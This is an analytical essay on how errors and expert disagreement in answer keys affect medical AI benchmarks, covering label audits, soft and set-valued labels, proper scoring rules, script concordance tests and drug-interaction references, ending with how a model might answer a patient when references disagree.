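Reviewing only disputed answers can also bias the corrected key. Suppose benchmark makers take the 85% model from the earlier example and ask experts to review every question on which it disagrees with the key. These are 5% of the questions, and the experts find and fix an error in the key on each one. They never see the 15% on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

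| Model | True accuracy | Score before the review | Score after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the key's | 90% | 74% | 78% |
| Errs only where the key errs | 85% | 95% | 100% |

Every correction the experts made was right, but the worse model now gets a perfect score on the benchmark. Reviewing the other model's disagreements as well would catch most of the shared mistakes, because that model is right on nine out of ten of them. But models often learn from the same sources, so the makers should also have experts check a random sample of questions where every model agrees with the key.

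How much a review misses depends on how well the flags pick out errors. Land and Bikel found a wrong or debatable key in 81% of flagged questions and 3% of unflagged ones. But they flagged fewer than 900 of about 19,000 questions, so more than a third of the problem keys were in unflagged questions. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had less success with a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The pairs it flagged were faulty only about 1.7 times as often as randomly chosen ones.

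### Whether correcting the key changes the ranking

The best-known early study of wrong test labels is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). They examined ten widely used image, text and audio datasets and estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. For ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the figure was 6%. Experts later checked a sample of ImageNet photographs that the researchers' program had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the ImageNet estimate to about 20%.

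Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image-recognition models, because the corrected photographs made up only about 3% of the test set. But on those photographs alone, the order nearly reversed. The model ranked first under the old labels fell to 29th under the new ones, and the model ranked last rose to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels, as the 85% model did in the example above.

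Part of the reversal may come from how the researchers found the errors. A network called ResNet-50 flagged the suspicious photographs and proposed new labels, which human reviewers accepted or rejected. Models similar to ResNet-50 would tend to produce the labels it proposed, and both ResNet-50 and the smaller, related ResNet-18 rose steeply.

Those models are long out of date, but recent studies of language models show a similar mix of stable and unstable rankings. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On 107 questions, all twelve models' answers differed from the key, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. Some of these questions had garbled answer options. Others depended on whether a qualified research finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", much like a dispute over whether an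 interaction is moderate or major.

Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys for the 107 questions that all the models missed and the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. The first group can't affect the ranking, because those questions lower every model's score equally, so the second group matters more. Opus 5.5 judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions but only 60 of the 445. Removing all 125 left the order of the twelve models unchanged.

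That supports the order of the models more than their scores. Dropping only the 65 questions that every model missed would raise the best model's score from 88.3% to about 90.2%. A language model did the auditing, and no clinician settled the doubtful cases, so the audit may have missed errors that all the models share.

Other audits have found that rankings do change. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that removing badly written multiple-choice questions from twelve benchmarks moved some of the ten models tested by up to two places. Removing the same number of questions at random had a smaller effect. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) also reports shifts on public leaderboards after faulty tasks were removed. These results are compatible with findings of stable rankings, because a few bad questions can reorder nearly tied models but won't close a ten-point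 gap.

Drug interaction benchmarks are probably at greater risk than most. The references disagree on far more than 3% of drug pairs, and they disagree in consistent directions. Micromedex, for example, tends to give higher ratings. A model that has learned one reference's rating patterns will therefore gain or lose points on many questions at once.

### When the key is disputed

Some answers in a key are open to dispute without being label errors. One MedCalc-Bench calculation converts a patient's dose of methadone, an opioid, into an equivalent dose of morphine. US guidance from before 2023 multiplies daily methadone doses above 60 mg by 12, while current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. For a patient taking 70 mg a day, the equivalent is 840 mg of morphine under the older rule and 329 mg under the current one. Some US states still publish the older rule, so a clinician could cite an official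 source for either number.

Elangovan and colleagues use a coin toss to show what disputed answers do to scores. Their model has three assumptions:

1. The answer in the key is the one most experts would choose.
2. If a share *p* of experts choose that answer, any other expert will choose it with probability *p*.
3. An expert's answer to one question doesn't affect the answer to another.

An expert's score then behaves like the number of heads from a biased coin. On average the expert scores *p*, and the chance of getting at least *k* out of *N* questions right is:

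P(score ≥ k) = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions from *N*. If 60% of experts follow the majority on each of 100 questions, the chance that another expert gets at least 80 right is about 1 in 60,000. If 90% follow the majority, the chance is 99%. Scores are less predictable on short tests, so with 60% agreement on ten questions, an expert has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right.

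A low score on disputed questions therefore doesn't show that an expert is bad, and such questions hardly separate experts from guessers. On yes-or-no questions with 60% agreement, an expert would be expected to score only 10 points higher than a coin flip, compared with 40 points higher at 90% agreement.

Elangovan and colleagues extend this to AI, arguing that with 60% agreement any classifier's expected accuracy is 60%. That goes too far, because 60% is the expected score of one randomly chosen expert, and a model doesn't have to behave like one. It could learn from many experts which answer is most common and give that answer every time, which would beat 60% without luck. Even the majority vote of nine independent experts would match the most common answer 73% of the time.

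### The chest X-ray test

To test the theory, Elangovan and colleagues also gave the chest X-rays mentioned earlier to several AI models, and compared them with the three radiologists who had not helped the other five set the key. One task was to say whether an image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. These are the results for Gemini 3:

| Agreement among the five | Images | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
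|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
| Four to one | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| Three to two | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |

The radiologists scored 22 F1 points higher than Gemini 3 on the unanimous images but slightly lower on the most contested ones. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern. A benchmark of only contested images would have made the models look as good as radiologists at a task where they were much worse.

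The F1 scores make the loss of the radiologists' lead look more complete than it was. The majority saw a device in 58% of the contested images, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.73, slightly better than the radiologists. The radiologists still led Gemini 3 by 5 points on accuracy, down from 26. But with only 50 images, a 5-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

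The result for an enlarged heart is even more striking but weaker evidence. Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 2 points of F1 across all the images and by 35 points on the unanimous ones. Only six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could produce most of that gap.

Contested questions also make it harder to compare models. On the most contested X-rays, Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3, while Gemini 3 did better on the unanimous ones. Larger samples suggest that such reversals are mostly due to chance. Elangovan and colleagues also looked at three sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In one set, the accuracy of four models ranged from 69% to 89% on about 5,800 unanimous questions, and from 50% to 61% on 1,600 questions that had split the human labelers three to two. The models ranked in the same order on both groups.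 With enough questions, disagreement among experts can act much like random errors in the key, narrowing the gaps between models but preserving their order.

### When the majority is wrong

In the coin-toss model, the majority's answer is correct by assumption, which suits judgments better than questions of fact. Researchers can test this assumption when an independent fact can settle the question.

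In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained image-recognition networks of five designs to classify photographs of skin lesions and found 823 photographs that all five got wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, chance would have produced about three such photographs at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the 823 photographs and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly.

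The dermatologists' majority diagnosis matched the label on 49 of 74 easier photographs (66%) but only 45 of 152 difficult ones (30%). These counts leave out photographs without a usable majority diagnosis. On the difficult ones, the majority missed all 14 cases of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

The researchers chose difficult photographs by finding ones where every network contradicted the label, so the difficult group would tend to include more of the wrong labels. But laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels they could trace in that group, so wrong labels probably explain little of the result. Poor image quality explains some of it, and dermatologists who see patients in person have more information than a photograph provides.

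An answer key based on the dermatologists' majority would therefore have been wrong about most of the difficult photographs. It would also have rewarded any network that made the same mistakes as the dermatologists. Agreement between models and experts is weaker evidence than it seems if both are given the same misleading picture. The twelve models that agreed on an answer different from a medical exam's key may be right, but their agreement doesn't prove it.

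A drug interaction benchmark could therefore include separate questions about facts, such as whether one drug raises the level of another, and about severity. It could check the factual answers against clinical studies and keep the majority rule for severity.

### What a benchmark should report

Elangovan and colleagues want benchmarks to publish separate results for each level of expert agreement, along with the number of questions, the number of experts per question and the share of positive answers. Splitting results by level of agreement works with ordinary accuracy and doesn't require a metric that weights each answer. In the anticoagulant study, the 107 pairs that all three references rated would get one score for the 39 unanimous pairs and another for the roughly 62 on which two references agreed. The six or so pairs with three different ratings are too few for a meaningful score.

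Even with 39 questions, a model that got 35 right would score 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 96%. A benchmark would need hundreds of undisputed questions to rank good models. It should still report results on disputed pairs, because clinicians will ask models about those too, but a small lead there is poor evidence that one model is better.

A report should also give the scores under each reference, because a single figure can be misleading. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* compared Micromedex and Drugs.com on 84 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Together, the two references listed 1,285 interacting pairs, and they gave the same severity for 481 of them, or 37%. But Micromedex listed 724 pairs and Drugs.com listed 1,122, so only 561 can have been in both. The severity matched for 86% of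 those shared pairs. Most of the apparent disagreement about severity came from pairs that only one reference listed.

A perfect copy of Drugs.com would match Micromedex's severity rating on 66% of the pairs that Micromedex lists, while a perfect copy of Micromedex would match Drugs.com's rating on only 43% of the pairs that Drugs.com lists. Reporting both scores, and counting missed pairs separately from wrong severity ratings, would show that the two references differ mainly in coverage, which an average of the two scores would hide.

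Benchmark makers should also have experts check a random sample of the answer key and publish the error rate with its confidence interval. They should say which models or references helped to create or correct the key, so that readers can look for shared errors. If one model leads under Micromedex and another leads under Lexicomp, the makers should publish both rankings and not name an overall winner.

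## Whether the target should be a distribution of answers

Publishing a separate score for each reference shows how much the choice of answer key matters, but each key still gives one answer per drug pair. A benchmark could instead record the disagreement in the answer key and reward a model for reproducing it. Studies of medical images give this idea some support. For drug interactions, however, three references are too few to measure how experts divide, and a model that predicts expert opinion accurately may still be wrong about how dangerous an interaction is.

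A key entry can take one of three forms. A hard label names one correct answer. A soft label gives each answer a weight, usually the share of experts who chose it. A set-valued key lists several acceptable answers. The ratings in Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com would produce these entries:

| Key entry | Dabigatran with atorvastatin | Apixaban with diclofenac |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label (middle rating) | Minor | Moderate |
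| Soft label | Minor 2/3, major 1/3 | Minor, moderate and major 1/3 each |
| Set-valued key (any reference's rating) | Minor or major | Minor, moderate or major |

### Scoring probabilities

With a soft label, the model can report a probability for each rating instead of picking one. A common way to grade such a report is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950. Pick one of the three references at random and look up its rating. The model's loss is:

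loss = Σ (p<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>k</sub>)², summed over the possible ratings

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the probability the model gave to rating *k*, and y<sub>k</sub> is 1 for the rating in the chosen reference and 0 for the others. A loss of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For dabigatran with atorvastatin, the chosen reference's rating is minor two times out of three.

| Model's report | Loss if the reference says minor | Loss if it says major | Expected loss |
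|---|---|---|---|
| Minor 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Minor 2/3, major 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Minor 1/2, major 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Certainty in "minor" usually costs nothing, but the occasional loss of 2 makes it worse on average than reporting the actual shares. Hedging too much also costs something. If q<sub>k</sub> is the share of references that give rating *k*, the expected loss has two parts:

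expected loss = Σ (p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)² + Σ q<sub>k</sub>(1 − q<sub>k</sub>)

The model controls only the first sum, which is zero when its probabilities equal the shares and positive otherwise. The second sum, 0.44 for this pair, comes from the disagreement itself. Statisticians call a rule like this strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss only by reporting what they really expect.

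A rule can use the shares and still lack this property. Suppose a model's score were the probability it gave to the chosen reference's rating. A model certain of "minor" would score 0.67 on average, and one that reported the true shares would score 0.56, so the rule would reward overconfidence.

The Brier score ignores the order of the ratings. A model that is certain of "moderate" for dabigatran with atorvastatin has an expected loss of 2, while one that is certain of "major" has 1.33, even though "moderate" is closer to the rating most of the references give. The ranked probability score accounts for the order by comparing cumulative probabilities, such as the probability of "moderate or lower". Under this score, the expected loss is 0.67 for a model certain of "minor", 1.00 for "moderate" and 1.33 for "major", so it is probably the better choice for severity.

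### Medical images

The best evidence that soft labels can change a benchmark's results comes from medical images. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) adapted two metrics that measure how well a model ranks cases. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Average precision (AP) is higher when positive cases are nearer the top of the model's ranking. Both normally count an image that six out of ten experts call positive the same as one that all ten call positive. In the soft versions, the first image counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

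Four invented drug pairs illustrate the difference. All three references rate the first pair as major, two rate the second as major, one rates the third as major, and none rates the fourth as major. Model A ranks the pairs in that order, and model B swaps the first two. Under majority labels, both models have an AUROC of 1, because both rank the two "major" pairs above the other two. The soft AUROC is 0.86 for model A and 0.78 for model B. Model A's ranking is the best possible, but its soft AUROC can't reach 1 because the disputed pairs count partly as major and partly as not major.

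Lionetti and colleagues tested four image-recognition networks on photographs of skin lesions and two collections of chest X-rays. The soft scores were lower and closer together, and the top-scoring network changed on several tasks. VGG-16, the oldest of the four designs, did best at judging the borders and colors of skin lesions and at finding three lung conditions on X-rays. The soft scores also ranked the networks more consistently when the researchers resampled the annotators' labels. That makes sense, since one changed vote can flip a majority label but changes a label's share of the votes only slightly.

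The four networks' scores are so close that a small change in measured quality could change the winner. Students rather than dermatologists rated the skin lesions. Lionetti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the soft rankings lead to better clinical decisions. Their metrics also handle only yes-or-no labels, so a severity benchmark would need a separate score for each threshold, such as "major or not".

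A soft label can itself be wrong, and *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this when grading AI classifiers. The photographs in the study showed 419 skin conditions, and several dermatologists ranked the most likely diagnoses for each case. Earlier work had merged the rankings by formula and kept only the top condition. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate many sets of weights for the conditions, all consistent with the rankings, and graded the classifiers against every set.

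For at least a quarter of the cases, the top diagnosis often changed from one set of weights to another. In one case the dermatologists' lists included both melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One classifier had hemangioma but not melanoma among its three suggestions, and another had both. Both classifiers would have been correct under an answer key that listed only hemangioma. The researchers tried two statistical models for generating the weights. The first classifier included the top diagnosis for 70% of the sets of weights under one model and 52% under the other, while the second included it for 100% and 99%.

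Depending on the weighting, a classifier's accuracy across the whole test set could vary by up to four percentage points. When the researchers scored the classifiers on whether their top two or three diagnoses matched the dermatologists', accuracy fell sharply and the classifiers' ranking changed.

Stutz and colleagues distinguish annotation uncertainty, which more or better annotators would reduce, from inherent uncertainty, which remains when a photograph doesn't show enough to determine the diagnosis. A test question that leaves out the dose and form of diclofenac also lacks necessary information, but the benchmark makers can add it.

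### The script concordance test

Medical schools have long used shares to grade single answers. In a script concordance test, examinees read a case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information, then choose a number from −2 (the new information nearly rules the idea out) to +2 (it makes the idea almost certain), with 0 for no effect. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives a sample item about a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side. The examinee suspects a stroke, then learns that she uses a vaginal estrogen cream daily.

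Custers (2018) explains in *The script concordance test* that the credit for an answer depends on how many members of an expert panel chose it, with full marks for the most popular answer. If 8 of 16 experts choose 0, 6 choose −1 and 2 choose −2, those answers earn 1, 0.75 and 0.25 points. For dabigatran with atorvastatin, the same rule would give 1 point for "minor", half a point for "major" and nothing for "moderate". In their guidelines, *Script Concordance Tests*, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) infer that close agreement with the panel reflects the best use of the information, but that inference fails if the panel shares a mistake.

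McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gave 750 such questions to four language models. GPT-4o scored highest with 63.6%, and o1-preview, a model designed to reason at length, scored 58.5%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but not senior trainees or fully qualified physicians. According to the trade magazine ICT&health, McCoy concluded that models often overrate trivial details, which would lose them points whenever the panel's answer was 0. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. *Medmarks* (2026), an open collection of medical benchmarks, still includes all 750 questions.

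Cautious middle answers score well, which is a known weakness of the scoring method. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated what an examinee would score on three real tests by answering 0 to every question.

| Test | Always 0 | Random answers | Medical students | Trainee doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 52.2 | 35.8 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| Neurology | 53.2 | 35.9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| General surgery | 51.7 | 42.6 | None took it | 68.1 |

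On the radiation oncology test, someone could have matched the average student without reading the questions. An earlier reanalysis by Lineberry and colleagues had found an even larger advantage on another test, where answering 0 to every question beat most examinees, though that test's panel had only eight members. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees answer this way, but a developer who trained a model on this kind of score could unintentionally teach it to do so.

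The proposed remedies have drawbacks. In the radiation oncology test, the trick stopped working once fewer than 7% of the questions had 0 as the panel's most common answer, but removing such questions means no longer testing whether someone can recognize irrelevant information. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale because panels can misunderstand the five-point one. But Lubarsky and colleagues found that random guessing would score 8 to 15 points higher on a three-point scale.

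For drug interactions, the cautious middle answer would be "moderate". The published totals in the anticoagulant study are enough to estimate how several strategies would score on the 107 pairs that all three references rate.

| Answers to the 107 pairs | Script concordance credit | Brier loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "Moderate" for every pair, with certainty | 79% | 0.80 |
| The same overall mix of probabilities for every pair | Not applicable | 0.52 |
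| Each pair's most common rating, with certainty | 100% | 0.46 |
| Each pair's exact shares | Not applicable | 0.29 |

A program that calls everything moderate would get 79% of the available credit. The Brier score penalizes this program, but a different fixed answer does well under it. A program that reports 60% moderate, 33% major and 7% minor for every pair scores nearly as well as one that gives the correct most common rating for each of the 107 pairs. A benchmark that uses either rule should therefore publish the best score a program can get by giving the same answer to every question.

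### The case for grading on shares

The argument for making a distribution the target has four premises:

1. Disagreement between experts carries information about the question.
2. The share of votes for each answer measures that information.
3. The key has enough votes to estimate the shares.
4. A good model would match the shares.

If all four claims hold, a benchmark should grade a model on how closely its probabilities match the experts' votes. For a benchmark built on drug references, only the claim that disagreement is informative holds, and even that claim needs a qualification.

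Good support for using a distribution as the target comes from a language task in which 100 people judged each of 3,113 questions. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained some models on the vote shares and others on the majority answers, in some cases softened by the same amount for every question. On new questions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.64 after training on vote shares and at most 0.49 after training on majority answers. The advantage remained when Kohli tested the models against annotators whose votes were not used in training. So people disagreed more about some questions than others for reasons that a model could learn from the text, not just because of careless clicking.

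Disagreement among specialists can be informative too, but some of it arises because individual experts are inconsistent. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals. They argue that differences between experts can reflect "genuine diversity in professional judgment", but also note that one expert may score the same proposal differently at another time. Disagreement between experts can be worth preserving in an answer key, but there is no reason to want a model to reproduce one expert's change of mood.

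Predictable disagreement between drug references may also reflect the publisher more than the drugs. Because Micromedex rates interactions strictly, a model could learn to expect at least one "major" rating for most drug pairs without learning anything about bleeding.

### What a vote share leaves out

The share of references that give an answer estimates the share of experts who would give it only if the references resemble a random sample of experts, and they don't. They come from a few publishers with different policies, and some of those publishers draw on the same sources. Replacing Micromedex with MediQ, which rarely rates anything severe, would make many soft labels milder even if no expert changed their opinion. More references wouldn't fix this if they were all written for the same market.

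Most pairs have fewer than three votes. When only one reference lists a pair, the soft label puts all its weight on that reference's rating. Elangovan and colleagues, whose coin-toss model treats agreement as a probability, point out that agreement is unknown, not 100%, when there is only one opinion.

A vote also doesn't show what the voter thinks of the other answers. Suppose ten pharmacists must choose between "monitor" and "lower the dose", and five choose each. All ten might accept either answer, or five might consider monitoring unsafe while the other five consider a lower dose ineffective. The soft label is 50–50 in both cases, but in the second, half the pharmacists would strongly object to whichever answer the model gave.

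Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable, which they call a response set. They study language models that grade other models' output, and they tested five on recognizing toxic comments. The usual method chooses the grader that best agrees with raters who had to pick a single answer. It selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the paper's own approach. The figure depends on the paper's definition of good performance, but the problem with forcing raters to pick one answer applies to any panel.

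A soft label also differs from Dawid–Skene probabilities, which estimate how likely each answer is to be the single true one. If 100 equally reliable and independent experts split 60 to 40, the soft label is 60%, while the Dawid–Skene probability can be close to 100%. Benchmark makers who publish "0.6" in an answer key need to specify whether it is a soft label or a Dawid–Skene probability.

### How many votes are enough

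Even if the references were a random sample of experts, three would be far too few to estimate the share of experts who favor an answer. The standard error of a share is √(q(1 − q)/n), where *q* is the true share and *n* is the number of votes. For a true share of two-thirds, it is 0.27 with three votes, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. The exact 95% confidence interval for two votes out of three is 9% to 99%.

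Three votes can't reliably distinguish near-consensus from division. If 90% of experts would rate an interaction minor, three randomly chosen experts would still disagree 27% of the time. If only 60% would, the three would be unanimous 28% of the time. The loss of 0.44 in the Brier calculation above is therefore exact for the three references but only a rough estimate for the profession.

The number of raters a benchmark needs depends on what it measures. Kohli repeated the training with fewer votes per question. About 10 votes were enough for most of the improvement in matching the overall vote shares, but learning which questions people dispute took between 20 and 50. Most benchmarks collect three to five. The shares depend mostly on the popular answer, which a few raters can identify, while recognizing a disputed question also requires a good estimate of the less popular answers.

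Other recent work gives a similar range. *Are we chasing ghosts? (2026)* found that 20 annotators per item give a reasonably reliable measure of polarization, and that adding more improves it little. For script concordance tests, Lubarsky and colleagues cite a minimum of 15 panel members when the stakes are high, and severely compromised reliability with fewer than 10. *ER-Reason (2025)*, a benchmark for emergency medicine, uses only three physicians for its script concordance questions because of the expertise and work involved.

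Comparing two models can take even more raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated one model that answered like the human raters and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then looked for the fewest ratings that could show the first was better. On two of their three datasets, the metrics that compare distributions needed 40 to 100 raters per item. Earlier work had suggested that 1,000 ratings in total, with more than 10 per item, could be enough.

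Part of the difference is that people usually rate many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Treating those ratings as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. In one dataset, people rated social media comments in batches of 20. When Pandita and colleagues took the batches into account, the number of ratings needed to compare two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. References are an extreme case of this problem. The 107 ratings from Micromedex all follow one editorial policy, so adding drug pairs does little to show how typical that policy is.

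Three ratings per item can be enough for a coarser question, such as whether a language model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test (2026)* tests this and recommends at least 100 items with panels of three. Its result stabilizes more slowly on datasets where people often disagree, which are the datasets where soft labels would be useful.

None of these numbers comes from pharmacists rating drug pairs, and ordinary annotators are much cheaper than pharmacists. But NOHARM's physicians produced 12,747 ratings, three for each action. At 20 ratings per action, the same effort could have covered about 637 actions. A benchmark could use hard labels for questions of fact and reserve expert time for a few hundred disputed judgments.

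### What a distribution should describe

The share of experts who call a drug combination dangerous is different from the probability that it will hurt someone. Suppose a benchmark has 50 independent pharmacists rate every pair, and 30% of them rate one interaction major. A patient who hears "30% major" will probably think there is a 30% chance of serious harm. But if every expert agreed that a pair causes a fatal reaction in one patient out of a thousand, they might all rate it major for that reason. The soft label would then be 100%, even though the chance of death is 0.1%.

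A distribution attached to a drug pair could describe any of three things:

| What the distribution describes | Example | Evidence needed to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | One of three references rates apixaban with diclofenac major | Votes from many independent experts |
| The chance of harm | About 3 additional bleeds per 100 patients who take an NSAID with an anticoagulant for a year | Outcomes in patients |
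| Variation between patients | The risk is higher after an ulcer and probably lower with a gel | Outcomes or expert advice for each kind of patient |

The Brier score works for all three, but the answer key has to match the question. If the question is how many patients will bleed, the key should come from patient outcomes. A distribution over patients often means the question is incomplete. If a drug combination is acceptable for two-thirds of patients and unsafe for the rest, "two-thirds acceptable" would be bad advice for nearly everyone, and a model that knows the patient's history should give a definite answer.

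Matching the shares also preserves errors. The evidence on dabigatran with atorvastatin suggests that Micromedex's "major" is a mistake. A model that had learned from the trial and the patient studies might put 95% on "minor" and 5% on "major". Its expected Brier loss would be 0.61, worse than the 0.44 for a model that put one-third on "major". Experts could correct the answer key before calculating the shares, but for this drug pair the correction would remove the disagreement.

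The case for matching the distribution of experts' answers is stronger when experts agree on the facts but weigh values differently. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Twenty-five physicians voted on the dilemmas, and in 24 of them neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Twelve language models answered each dilemma ten times. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas, and the variation in a model's answers was almost unrelated to how evenly the physicians had split.

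Chandak and colleagues call this a lack of distributional pluralism, meaning that a model's answers don't occur in the same proportions as the physicians'. They worry that a hospital using one model would give every patient advice based on the same priorities. Four of the models gave the patient's autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The physicians were a convenience sample, mostly from American academic medicine, and the researchers chose cases that involve a conflict of values, so the 44% figure and the 24 divided cases may not be typical of medicine.

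The worry is reasonable, but random answers are a poor remedy. If physicians split 55 to 45 between two treatments, a model that matched them would recommend one treatment to 55% of identical patients and the other to 45%. Chance would determine which advice a patient received, when the patient's own wishes should determine it. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-related details of a case, three models changed their recommendation 23% of the time, compared with less than 9% when the case was only reworded. It is more useful for advice to vary with the patient's values in this way than to vary at random.

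The models also did better on what Chandak and colleagues call Overton pluralism, which means presenting the range of reasonable views. On average, the models' explanations mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both options equally. A benchmark can grade this without requiring the final recommendation to vary.

An evaluation can also include direct questions about expert opinion, such as "What share of hospital pharmacists would rate this interaction major?" A soft label is a fair target for this question if enough pharmacists have voted. A model could answer 30% to this question and "minor" to a separate question about which rating the evidence supports. Grading the two answers separately would show whether the model is accurate about expert opinion and about the drugs' effects.

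### When several answers should count

A set-valued key is better when a clinician has to choose one action and more than one would be good practice. For carvedilol with empagliflozin, Lexicomp advises monitoring and Micromedex advises adjusting the dose. If a panel accepts both for the patient in the question, a model that recommends either should get full credit, regardless of which is more popular. The panel can be smaller than a soft label requires because it doesn't have to estimate whether experts split 50–50 or 70–30.

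The set should contain the answers experts would accept after seeing the evidence, which may differ from those in the references. Accepting every published rating for dabigatran with atorvastatin would make both "avoid" and "no action needed" correct, although at least one must be bad advice. The evidence for that pair supports a hard label of "minor". For apixaban with diclofenac tablets, the bleeding studies rule out "minor", but experts could still argue for either "moderate" or "major", so a set of those two would be defensible.

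Panel members can build such a set by marking every acceptable answer, as in Guerdan and colleagues' response sets. The benchmark could include each answer that at least half of the panel accepts. It should also record how many members accepted each answer, because one that 51% accept could easily fall below half with a different panel. The makers could also label some answers unacceptable, such as approving a combination that every member would avoid, and penalize those more heavily than other answers outside the set.

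Larger sets of acceptable answers make guessing easier. If two of three severity ratings are acceptable on every question, random guessing scores 67% on average, and a model that always outputs "moderate" may score 100%. Guessing is less of a problem for questions about specific actions, because an answer like "reduce the dose by half and check kidney function in a week" is hard to guess. When there are few options, the benchmark should report the score for guessing beside each model's result and include enough questions with only one acceptable answer to detect a model that always chooses the middle option.

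## What a model should say when references disagree

Benchmark makers can accept two severity ratings for apixaban with diclofenac, or drop the pair, but that doesn't settle how a model should advise a patient who is deciding whether to start a new prescription or who has already been taking both drugs. The model's reply therefore needs its own standard, which depends on who is asking and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

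### Five replies to one question

Suppose a man takes dabigatran for an irregular heartbeat. His doctor has just prescribed atorvastatin, and he asks a model whether he can take the two together. These are full replies under five rules:

| Rule | Reply |
|---|---|
| Follow a named source, here Micromedex | "Micromedex rates this interaction as major and advises avoiding the combination. Ask your doctor about a different treatment before you start atorvastatin." |
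| Take the most cautious rating | "No. These drugs have a major interaction that could cause serious bleeding. Do not take them together." |
| Take the majority | "Yes. Drug references rate this interaction as minor, so you don't need to change anything." |
| Report the disagreement | "References disagree about this combination. Micromedex rates it major and advises avoiding it. Lexicomp and Drugs.com rate it minor and advise no action. Please ask your doctor or pharmacist." |
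| Act on expected harm | "Yes, you can start atorvastatin as prescribed. One reference advises against the combination, but two others see no need for action, and a large study found no extra bleeding in people who added atorvastatin to an anticoagulant like yours. Dabigatran can cause bleeding by itself, so get medical help quickly if you have black stools, blood in your urine or bleeding that won't stop. Don't stop dabigatran on your own, because it protects you from a stroke. Do you have kidney disease, or take any other medicines? Either could change this advice." |

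The most cautious reply is advice not to combine the drugs. It is also the most dangerous reply if the man misreads it, because it doesn't specify which drug to leave out and he might stop the dabigatran.

The majority reply gives good advice here but misdescribes the references, because it hides Micromedex's dissent.

Reporting the disagreement is accurate, but the man still doesn't know whether to take the tablet. The expected-harm reply answers that question, but it requires an estimate of how likely the danger is and a view of how bad each mistake would be, neither of which the other rules need.

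### When a warning is worth giving

Let *p* be the probability that a combination is dangerous. L<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of staying silent about a real danger, and L<sub>false</sub> is the cost of a needless warning. If a correct warning prevents the harm, the two choices have these expected costs:

Warn: (1 − p) × L<sub>false</sub>

Stay silent: p × L<sub>miss</sub>

Warning is cheaper when p × L<sub>miss</sub> is greater than (1 − p) × L<sub>false</sub>, which rearranges to:

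p > L<sub>false</sub> / (L<sub>false</sub> + L<sub>miss</sub>)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as giving a needless warning, the threshold for warning is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. The pair with a probability of 0.13 in the Dawid–Skene example should therefore get a warning, even though "no interaction" is by far the more likely label.

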